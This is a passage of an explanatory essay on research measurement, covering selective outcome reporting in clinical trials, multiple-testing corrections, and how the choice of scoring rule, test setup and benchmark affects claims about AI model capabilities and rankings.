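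Rough arithmetic suggests that these are not two descriptions of the same association. If 10% of non-users have clinical symptoms, and heavy users are three standard deviations above them in social media use, then with a correlation of 0.06, heavy users' average symptoms would be about 0.19 standard deviations higher than non-users'. About 14% of heavy users would have clinical symptoms, compared with 20% if the share doubled.

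Other choices must therefore explain part of the difference. Kelly and colleagues looked at social media alone, used depression as the outcome, and compared the extremes, where the association may be stronger. Many of Orben and Przybylski's outcomes were the short, unreliable measures that Del Giudice and Gangestad criticised for shrinking effects. Orben and Przybylski also controlled for closeness to parents. If heavy use damages that closeness, adjusting for it hides some of the harm.

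The average link between all screen use and all kinds of well-being can be weak even if heavy social media use is more strongly linked to depression. Because the 0.4% figure covers all screen use, it is little help to a parent worried about social media in particular, and we can infer little about television from the doubling. Neither result shows that screens make teenagers unhappy, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

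### When researchers report only some outcomes

If a treatment has no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. With ten independent tests, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A researcher who reports only the significant outcome can make it look as if they ran only one test.

Outcomes measured in the same people are usually correlated, which lowers the probability of at least one false positive. With ten outcomes, this probability is about 29% if each pair of test results correlates at 0.5, about 17% at 0.8, and 5% if the outcomes are identical. The average number of false positives is 0.5 in every case, so fewer studies have any, but those that do tend to have several, as in a multiverse analysis.

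Medical researchers are supposed to prevent selective reporting by registering their outcomes before a trial begins. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether they keep to those plans. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, it compared the outcomes in the article with those in the protocol or registry entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that allow authors to change outcomes only if they say so.

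Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that required a correction. The trials' authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the main ones on which a trial is judged, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial on average. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two journals rejected every letter they received.

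These figures measure how often authors departed from their plans without saying so, but not how often they did it to get a better result. Some of the added outcomes may have been harmless. For 38 trials, no pre-trial protocol was public, so Goldacre and colleagues used registry entries, which some editors considered less reliable. They also cite a review that included eight studies of how switching outcomes affected significance. In those studies, it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

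Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, estimated how much bias selective reporting could cause. They used data from ten replication projects in psychology, in which many laboratories had followed the same registered plan. For each of 294 studies, they computed the results, usually thousands, that the laboratory could have obtained by excluding different participants or combining questionnaire items differently.

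In 205 of the studies (70%), none of these results was significant in the predicted direction, so manufacturing a significant result may be harder than many people assume. The other 30% had at least one, which is still a high rate. Most of the projects had found average effects indistinguishable from zero, and if there is no effect, a single planned test is significant in the predicted direction only about 2.5% of the time.

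Selection also distorted the pooled results. When Olsson-Collentine and colleagues took the most significant result in the predicted direction from each laboratory and averaged across laboratories, the standardised effects rose by 0.10 to 0.48. The largest rise, from −0.03 to 0.45, was in an experiment on whether time pressure makes people more generous. Many laboratories had no significant result to choose, but selection still produced small shifts in the same direction, which do not cancel out in an average. Standard adjustments for publication bias did not correct the estimates, and larger samples did not reliably reduce the variation that makes selection possible.

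Olsson-Collentine and colleagues did not let the laboratories switch to a different outcome. They warn that the reassuring 70% figure may not apply to outcome switching, because different outcomes are less closely correlated than different analyses of the same one. They also found that the choice that mattered most in one laboratory often mattered little in another, so the pattern in a single multiverse analysis may not recur in new data.

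### Remedies and what they cost

Naming one primary outcome in advance prevents researchers from choosing a favourable one later, but they may choose badly at the start. Researchers who had registered irregular heartbeats as their primary outcome could have followed their plan perfectly and still recommended a lethal drug. Journal editors responding to *COMPare* similarly wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good argument for letting researchers change a poorly chosen outcome, provided they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct reporting, and declared two late additions to their own outcomes.

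If several outcomes matter, researchers can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so with ten tests, each has to reach 0.005 instead of 0.05. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, but it makes real effects harder to detect. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level has about a 50% chance at 0.005, and would need about 70% more patients to restore the 80% chance.

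Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni, never detects fewer effects and can detect more. With ten tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Both methods are stricter than necessary when outcomes are strongly correlated, and researchers can use resampling to account for the correlation. No correction works if researchers leave some tests out of the count.

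Researchers can also combine the outcomes into a summary index, for example by averaging the standardised outcomes, and run only one test. An index can be more accurate than any of its parts. Del Giudice and Gangestad calculate that if four measures each correlate at 0.60 with the construct, and have nothing else in common, their sum correlates with it at 0.83. But if two of the four are unrelated to the construct, the correlation falls to 0.55, which is lower than the 0.60 for one good measure alone.

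An index can also hide where an effect lies. If those four good measures each show an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, the index shows about 0.55. If only one of them does, the index shows about 0.14, and most trials would not detect it. Opposite effects can cancel out completely. If the index is formative, meaning that its parts make up the construct, researchers also have to justify the weights. An average of heart rhythm and survival would have made the CAST drugs look better than they were. Researchers should therefore publish the parts alongside the index.

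### Choosing which benchmark results to publish

AI developers usually choose which benchmark results to announce, and they rarely register the list in advance. Suppose two equally good models are tested on ten unrelated benchmarks, and chance determines which one leads on each. Each developer then has a 95% chance of finding at least three benchmarks on which its own model is ahead. Both could publish accurate charts in which their own model leads on every benchmark shown.

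A developer can also choose among versions of a model. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two anonymous answers. The announcement disclosed that the score belonged to an experimental chat version. The model that people could download was different, and it later ranked much lower. Singh and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of their analysis.

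Testing many variants inflates the best score even if nobody intends to mislead. If 27 equally good variants each have a score with a standard error of 6 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high on average. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine, and new votes on the winner alone would show how much. The corrected score would not help buyers if the developer then released a different model. Developers could commit in advance to a list of benchmarks and to testing the version they release. They would sometimes need to change the list, because benchmarks can become too easy or leak into training data, and they could declare the change, following the same rule as medical researchers.

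## Do findings about AI progress survive a change of scoring rule?

Rankings of AI systems survive some changes of scoring rule, but claims about the size of a lead or the speed of progress often do not. Converting only the final scores to another scale keeps the systems in the same order, but changing how each task is scored can reorder them.

### Rescaling a score

Suppose a developer's best model scores 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark in three successive years. The gains are 40 points and then 9, so progress seems to be slowing. But the error rate fell from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, a fivefold cut followed by a tenfold one, so progress also seems to be speeding up. Both descriptions are accurate. Any increasing function of the score preserves the models' ranking, but it can change the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

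Converting each task's score before averaging is riskier because it can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose system C earns 0.6 on each of two tasks, while system D earns 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. C has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.55. If the evaluator squares each score first, the averages become 0.36 for C and 0.505 for D. Squaring never changes which system did better on a single task, but it takes more away from a middling score than from a very high or very low one. Exact match is an extreme version that turns every score below 1 into 0, so C averages 0 and D averages 0.50.

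Tasks with many steps have a similar effect. If a task requires ten correct steps, and a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Probability that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

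Between the last two rows, the system gets only 0.4 more steps right on average, but its success rate rises by 30 points. An evaluator who counts completed tasks will see much faster progress at this stage than one who counts correct steps.

The ranking stays the same under both scoring rules here only because errors are independent and every task has ten steps. If a system's errors all fall in the same tasks, for instance because it misreads a fifth of the questions and gets every step of those wrong, its accuracy per step is 0.80 and it completes 80% of the tasks. A system with independent errors and an accuracy of 0.95 per step completes only 60%, so it is more accurate per step but completes fewer tasks.

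### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. In one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design.

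If abilities appear this suddenly, developers cannot use small models to predict the abilities of larger ones, including dangerous abilities.

Wei and colleagues recognised that exact match could make gradual progress look sudden. On six of the tasks, they also measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the correct answer. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only chooses among a few options.

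In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric was the main cause of these sudden rises in accuracy. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the probability *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens, all of which must be right, is roughly *p* to the power *L*. The longer the answer, the more sudden the rise in accuracy looks.

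Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same arithmetic answers from four GPT-3 models in two ways. As the models grew, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. The researchers also suspected that earlier tests were too small to detect weak abilities. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer right only 0.24% of the time, so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

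Schaeffer and colleagues responded to the point about classification by arguing that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. The model gets full marks if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a failure into a success. The Brier score has no such threshold, because it is the squared error of the model's probabilities. When they applied it to tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared. They also used a strict metric to create jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps.

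Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language-model tests, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two metrics were. If 90% of all results had used them, 92% would be no surprise. The experiments that held the models' answers fixed are stronger evidence, because only the metric changed. Still, Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

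In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of twelve datasets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, two of exam questions and two of maths problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

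Du and colleagues still found the threshold on both exam datasets when they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option, a continuous metric. The size of the test does not explain the threshold either. The English exam dataset, MMLU, has 14,042 four-option questions, so chance would rarely move a guessing model's score more than about 0.7 points from 25%.

The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, yet the second has half the error. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models achieved this only after they passed the threshold. Du and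 colleagues also calculated that, on the four tasks where LaMDA's jumps had disappeared, only the largest LaMDA model had beaten the guessing baseline, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the Brier score by the number of options. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends on what a metric shows about mastery of the task as well as on its mathematical form.

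Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two exam datasets. They scored the maths problems by exact match, so the flat stretch in those results could be the effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described. The threshold of 2.2 also depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it does not carry over to other families of models. Past that threshold, performance rises gradually rather than jumping.

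Later work suggests that some jumps have causes other than the metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. The results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous metric, the model's loss on its worst token. A gradual rise in the share of successful training runs could therefore look like a sudden jump. If 10% of runs learn to add at one model size and 60% do at the next, the average improves moderately, but a developer who trains one model at each size may see the ability go from absent to present.

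A smooth metric can also hide an abrupt change. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare. Statistics on the words it produced changed abruptly as it moved from fragments to real words, but the loss curve showed no break. This was one small model, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

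Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reviewed the literature and concluded that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. They think both sides have relied too heavily on benchmark curves, because internal reorganisation and abrupt curves can each occur without the other. They would prefer researchers to identify a mechanism inside the model and show that changing it changes the behaviour. Researchers have tested few of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

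Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that a jump in score under a strict metric is poor evidence of a jump in the model's ability, and that many reported jumps disappear under a smoother metric, but they have not shown that all do. Du and colleagues have shown that a model can keep getting better at predicting text while its answers to some exam questions remain no better than guesses. Developers can therefore sometimes forecast an ability by measuring accuracy per step, but only if that accuracy has started to rise. For someone who needs every digit of an answer to be right, the jump in exact-match accuracy matters whatever its cause.

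### Repeated attempts

An AI system often gives different answers to the same question, so evaluators have to decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed. Suppose one system always solves the same 70% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another solves every task with probability 0.7 on each attempt.

| Outcome measure | Consistent system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 70% | 70% |
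| At least one success in five attempts | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 70% | 0.7⁵ = 17% |

This is another case of rescaling each task's score before averaging. If a system solves a task with probability *p*, the second row replaces *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, and the third replaces it with *p*⁵. Both functions increase with *p*, but the second row raises the score on tasks that the system solves only sometimes, while the third lowers it. A system that solved each task with probability 0.6 would be behind on a single attempt but would solve 99% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

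The choice of scoring rule should depend on how people will use the system. Counting any success makes sense if someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as when a computer checks a mathematical proof. Without such a check, the user may not know which of the five answers to accept. If each question has one correct answer and the user accepts any answer that appears at least three times, the erratic system would score about 84%. Requiring five successes suits a user who will give the system the same kind of job every day and cannot tolerate a failure.

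Running each task once cannot distinguish a consistent system, which always solves the same 70% of tasks, from an erratic one, which has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Two attempts reveal the difference, because the consistent system succeeds twice on 70% of the tasks and the erratic one on about 49%. The scoring rule also affects whether a change counts as progress. If a developer turned the erratic system into the consistent one, the single-attempt score would stay the same, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts would drop by 30 points, and the share solved in all five would rise by 53.

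Extra attempts usually help less on real benchmarks than they help the erratic system, whose failure rate shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, from 30% to 9% to 2.7%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes published results in which the failure rate falls more slowly, and cites a study that attributes this partly to the mix of easy and hard questions. A question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of one success, so the hardest questions hold the score down long after the model has solved the others.

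### A gap that grows on one metric and shrinks on another

Fogelson and colleagues mainly ask whether developers with small budgets will catch up with the richest ones. They imagine a leader whose spending on computing grows exponentially and a follower whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so the follower also improves, but more slowly than the leader.

On any metric with a maximum, such as a benchmark score from 0 to 100%, the gap between two AI systems eventually shrinks to nothing because both keep approaching the same limit. On a metric without a maximum, the gap usually persists. Under mild conditions, it disappears only if the metric grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is the amount of computing adjusted for better hardware and algorithms. Log log *C* itself grows extremely slowly, since squaring *C* adds only 0.69 to it.

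They illustrate this with the 50% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) at which a system succeeds half the time. In their illustration, the leader's horizon doubles every seven months and the follower moves along the same path at about 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their published constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
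|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,325 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92.4% |

The gap in time horizon grows from less than an hour to about 1,300 hours, while the gap in success on one-hour tasks rises from 22 points to 33, then falls to about 7. Both columns come from the same assumed trend, and the leader is ahead in every row on both metrics, so the choice of metric affects only the conclusion about the gap. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, not forecasts.

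A simple model shows how the success rate on a fixed task relates to the length of task a system can complete. If each step of a task fails independently with probability *ε*, the longest task that a system can complete half the time has about 0.69/*ε* steps. Halving the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% per step therefore doubles this length from about 69 steps to 138. On a ten-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 95%.

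Success rates can also show a growing gap if we compare failures. After two years, the follower fails on one-hour tasks about 1.4 times as often as the leader, and after eight years about 37 times as often. A company that pays a large penalty for each failure may care more about that ratio than the 7-point gap. In chess, by contrast, the strongest programs may continue to improve for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already beat a world champion, so the difference hardly matters to someone who only wants to beat humans.

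The choice of metric matters for policy. If the concern is whether a model can do some fixed dangerous task, restricting a rival's access to computing only delays the rival. If the concern is a capability with no ceiling, such as the length of the projects a model can complete, the restrictions could preserve a lead indefinitely. Both conclusions rely on assumptions about the distant future, including that the leader's spending will keep growing exponentially and that algorithmic improvements will spread to everyone. The mathematics also does not establish how soon a gap will close, and in the table the gap in success rates is wider after four years than after two.

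When only first place counts, as in a contest for a single contract, neither kind of gap matters much, because the leader could win every time with an advantage too small to notice.

### The test setup

A score can also change when evaluators give the model different tools or memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal and rules by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the two setups.

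In the standard setup described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. According to ARC Prize, the standard setup compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapted one tests how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. In clinical-trial terms, the two setups have different estimands. Unlike a change of scoring rule, a change of setup also alters what the model does, so rescoring the results from one setup cannot produce the results from the other.

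The setup also affects conclusions about progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 points on the standard setup and by 0.1 on the adapted one, where there was almost no room to improve. Comparing the older model's standard score with the newer model's adapted score would give a gain of 37 points, most of it due to the setup.

The apparent value of extra reasoning also depends on the setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, which is too close to the ceiling to tell whether extra reasoning would help on harder games. The clearer difference there was in cost, which fell from $23,457 with reasoning off to $17,332 at the maximum setting.

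## Do AI benchmarks that claim to test the same ability agree?

Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, usually rank AI models similarly. But they agree about as well with benchmarks of other capabilities, so the agreement is weak evidence that any of them measures the ability it is named after. Benchmarks of the same aspect of safety often rank models differently.

### How often developers check

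Many benchmark developers never check whether their benchmark agrees with others that claim to test the same ability. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 35.2% compared the new benchmark with existing ones for similar abilities, which is a first step towards testing convergent validity. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but this could be as little as using real-world tasks or arguing that the design captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers cannot tell whether two benchmarks really disagree about which model is better or the difference is just noise.

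Unclear definitions make it harder to compare benchmarks. Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts that experts define differently, such as harmlessness. Two benchmarks that claim to test the same ability can therefore measure different things.

These percentages are approximate because agreement between two reviewers who read the same article averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers from leading conferences up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

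### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. Developers describe their benchmarks inconsistently, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under eleven labels of their own, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal (declining harmful requests). For each pair of benchmarks, they then calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

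They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. On four of these, the best model scored barely higher than the median model. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. bAbI's instructions, for example, asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those with the same capability label agreed much better than those with the same safety label, with an average correlation 0.29 higher. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content), the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative.

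Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept such as bias may cover many behaviours. A model might avoid racial stereotypes in its stories but still favour some job applicants over others. Both behaviours could be part of bias without rising and falling together, like the signs in the Apgar score. What counts as safe can also depend on the user and the task. Whether or not the benchmarks are badly made, a good score on one bias benchmark is a poor predictor of the score on another.

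The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because two with the same capability label agreed no better on average than two with different labels. This excludes summarisation, which did stand apart. The benchmarks therefore pass Campbell and Fiske's check for convergent validity but fail their check for discriminant validity.

Answers to individual questions showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues compared item response models that used one ability for two benchmarks with models that used a separate ability for each. They measured how often a model predicted a higher chance of success for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this figure by an average of 1.6 percentage points when both benchmarks tested reasoning, and by 1.1 points when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge. A single ability therefore described reasoning and knowledge together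 at least as well as it described reasoning alone.

The method can detect a large difference between benchmarks. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly declines harmless requests. Their rankings correlated at −0.42 with those from refusal benchmarks, and modelling refusal and over-refusal as separate abilities improved the predictions by 6.2 points. The two kinds of benchmark clearly reward different behaviour, but they may still measure a single trait, since caution improves a model's scores on refusal and worsens them on over-refusal. An item response model with one ability cannot represent these opposite effects unless researchers reverse the scores on one kind of benchmark.

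### Labels and formats

Two benchmarks can also agree because they share a design. Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. Desai and colleagues found that correlations were on average 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark for different groups than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should agree better than one benchmark's gender and race scores.

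They also tested whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicts how well two benchmarks agree. This analysis covered the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, which used three formats: multiple choice, free response scored by exact match, and free response judged by another language model. Both label and format predicted agreement, but format had the larger coefficient (0.275, compared with 0.138 for label). When the researchers grouped the formats into judged and not judged, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058. Using a different judge on four of the benchmarks made almost no difference.

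The second pair of coefficients probably overstates the effect of format. The judged benchmarks in this analysis all appear to test refusal, while the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks use the other two formats. Two benchmarks that share a format therefore nearly always both test refusal or both test capabilities. Since capability benchmarks agree regardless of their labels, format would predict agreement well even if it had no effect on it.

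SG-Bench gives a cleaner comparison because it has a multiple-choice test of refusal. That test's ranking of the models was closer to the rankings from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from judged refusal benchmarks. But the test may differ from the judged benchmarks in more than format, because picking the safe option from a list is not the same as declining a harmful request.

Some benchmarks may measure something other than what their labels suggest. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly.

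Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This comparison is a weak test, because the bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that any benchmark affected by general ability might show the same pattern. But the content of the questions makes it plausible that BBQ accuracy depends partly on reasoning. A stereotyped answer can still harm users if it comes from poor reasoning, so BBQ accuracy remains worth knowing, but a higher score doesn't prove that a developer has reduced bias. Among the bias benchmarks that Desai and colleagues studied, BBQ accuracy was the only one that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

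Knowledge can also make a model look more biased. In DecodingTrust-Fair, models predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and the predictions are compared across groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequalities may predict larger gaps and so get a worse score. Scores on this benchmark correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

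Desai and colleagues repeated the analyses separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Eight of their nine main results held in both groups, so these patterns do not come only from old, weak models. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was larger among the newer models, at 0.38 compared with 0.21.

### Why do most scores rise together?

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for the fact that some models do better at almost everything, and this could hide real differences between reasoning and knowledge. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that compared 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. When nearly all tests correlate like this, factor analysis usually finds a general factor.

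A general factor could arise because models differ mainly in one broad ability, something like intelligence. It could also arise if separate abilities improve together as developers build newer and larger models. Or developers may train their models on similar mixtures of material, so that the models with more or better training do well on every test.

Improvement in models over time can produce a strong correlation between two tests, as an invented example shows. Suppose the average score on each test is 40 for models released in the first year, 50 in the second and 60 in the third. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5, and the two tests are uncorrelated. Across all three years, the tests correlate at 0.73, because later models do better on both.

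Researchers can remove the effect of date or size from the scores and see how much the correlation falls. A large drop does not rule out a broad ability, since the adjustment would also remove correlation produced by a broad ability that grew over time. The correlation that remains is more informative, because growth cannot explain it if the adjustment is accurate.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to recognising sarcasm. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. To adjust for model size, Kearns then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. This lowered the average correlation to 0.48.

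Size therefore explains part of the agreement, but much of it remains. Differences in training may explain some of the rest, because two models with the same number of parameters can have very different training data. Some may also be a method effect, since the subtasks all use multiple-choice scoring.

Kearns goes further, arguing that the single dominant factor found by an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores is best explained as a stand-in for model size. That factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on it. Kearns's preferred statistical model, which includes size, has three factors that account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The first mostly reflects counting and other simple tasks, the second common-sense judgement and sarcasm, and the third keeping track of information over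 several steps.

However, the preferred model also converts the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the bottom and top. When Kearns made this conversion but left size out, the dominant factor still split, and the three shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The number of abilities researchers find can therefore depend on how they express the scores.

Kearns also tested how well the preferred model predicts scores on a subtask left out of the fitting. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three abilities are a reasonable hypothesis that the evidence does not yet establish.

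### Is economic usefulness a separate ability?

Some recent benchmarks imitate paid work, and companies may use them to decide which model to buy. These benchmarks deserve a separate place on a leaderboard if they measure something that other tests miss. Zhu examined whether they do, using scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The data included twelve benchmarks, four of which Zhu classed as economic: GDPval, which covers professional tasks, and three tests of multi-step work with software tools. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

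Zhu first used factor analysis to test whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own, keeping a factor only if it accounted for more variance than factors in random data of the same size usually do. The main factor accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the twelve benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.8. The next accounted for less than one benchmark's worth, below its threshold of 1.6. Only one factor met this standard after adjustment for release date as well, so Zhu found no separate economic ability in this test.

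The number of factors depends partly on the rule used to choose it. Zhu notes that earlier researchers found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, using different tests and different rules. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway and adjusted for date, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. However, a hard coding benchmark that Zhu had not classed as economic (0.82) and a knowledge test that penalises false answers (0.69) also loaded mainly on that factor, so even it was not specifically economic.

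Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the largest of the three factors. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This suggests that growth over time contributes to this general factor, but the drop of 14.9 points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no drop. When the analysis used one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

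Zhu set a threshold of 15 points in advance and reported that the main analysis missed it. The threshold came from a misreading of Kearns, in which adjusting for size had cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. Changing the scale raised the largest factor's share to 91.8% in Zhu's data, the opposite of its effect in Kearns's.

In the other test, Zhu checked whether several dimensions predict economic scores better than one. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. One version used only a model's average score on those benchmarks, and the other used its scores on three factors. Zhu repeated the comparison with four prediction methods. Positive numbers mean that three factors predicted better, and the errors are in squared standard deviations.

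| Prediction method | Reduction in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | −0.23 |
| Gradient boosting (decision trees) | −0.18 |

With ridge regression, the 95% interval for the reduction was 0.019 to 0.055, which excludes zero. The gain was modest: the average score alone explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. With the tree-based methods, three factors made the predictions clearly worse.

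Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made smaller errors, which is reasonable with only 96 configurations. But the analysis plan did not specify a method, and Zhu chose ridge regression after seeing the errors. The narrow interval therefore makes the test look more conclusive than it is.

Even if we accept the linear result, it does not show that economic benchmarks measure something new. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, with an average gain of 0.048, and a score is more redundant when the other benchmarks predict it more accurately. The result suggests that the twelve benchmarks together reflect more than one dimension. Zhu acknowledges that to find out whether the economic ones add anything, researchers would have to leave out all four at once or compare the scores with an outside standard, such as performance in real jobs.

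Zhu concludes that a leaderboard ranking of models released many months apart largely reflects which ones are newer. Buyers usually choose among models available at the same time, so they learn more from comparing models with similar release dates.

### Do rankings agree more after equal preparation?

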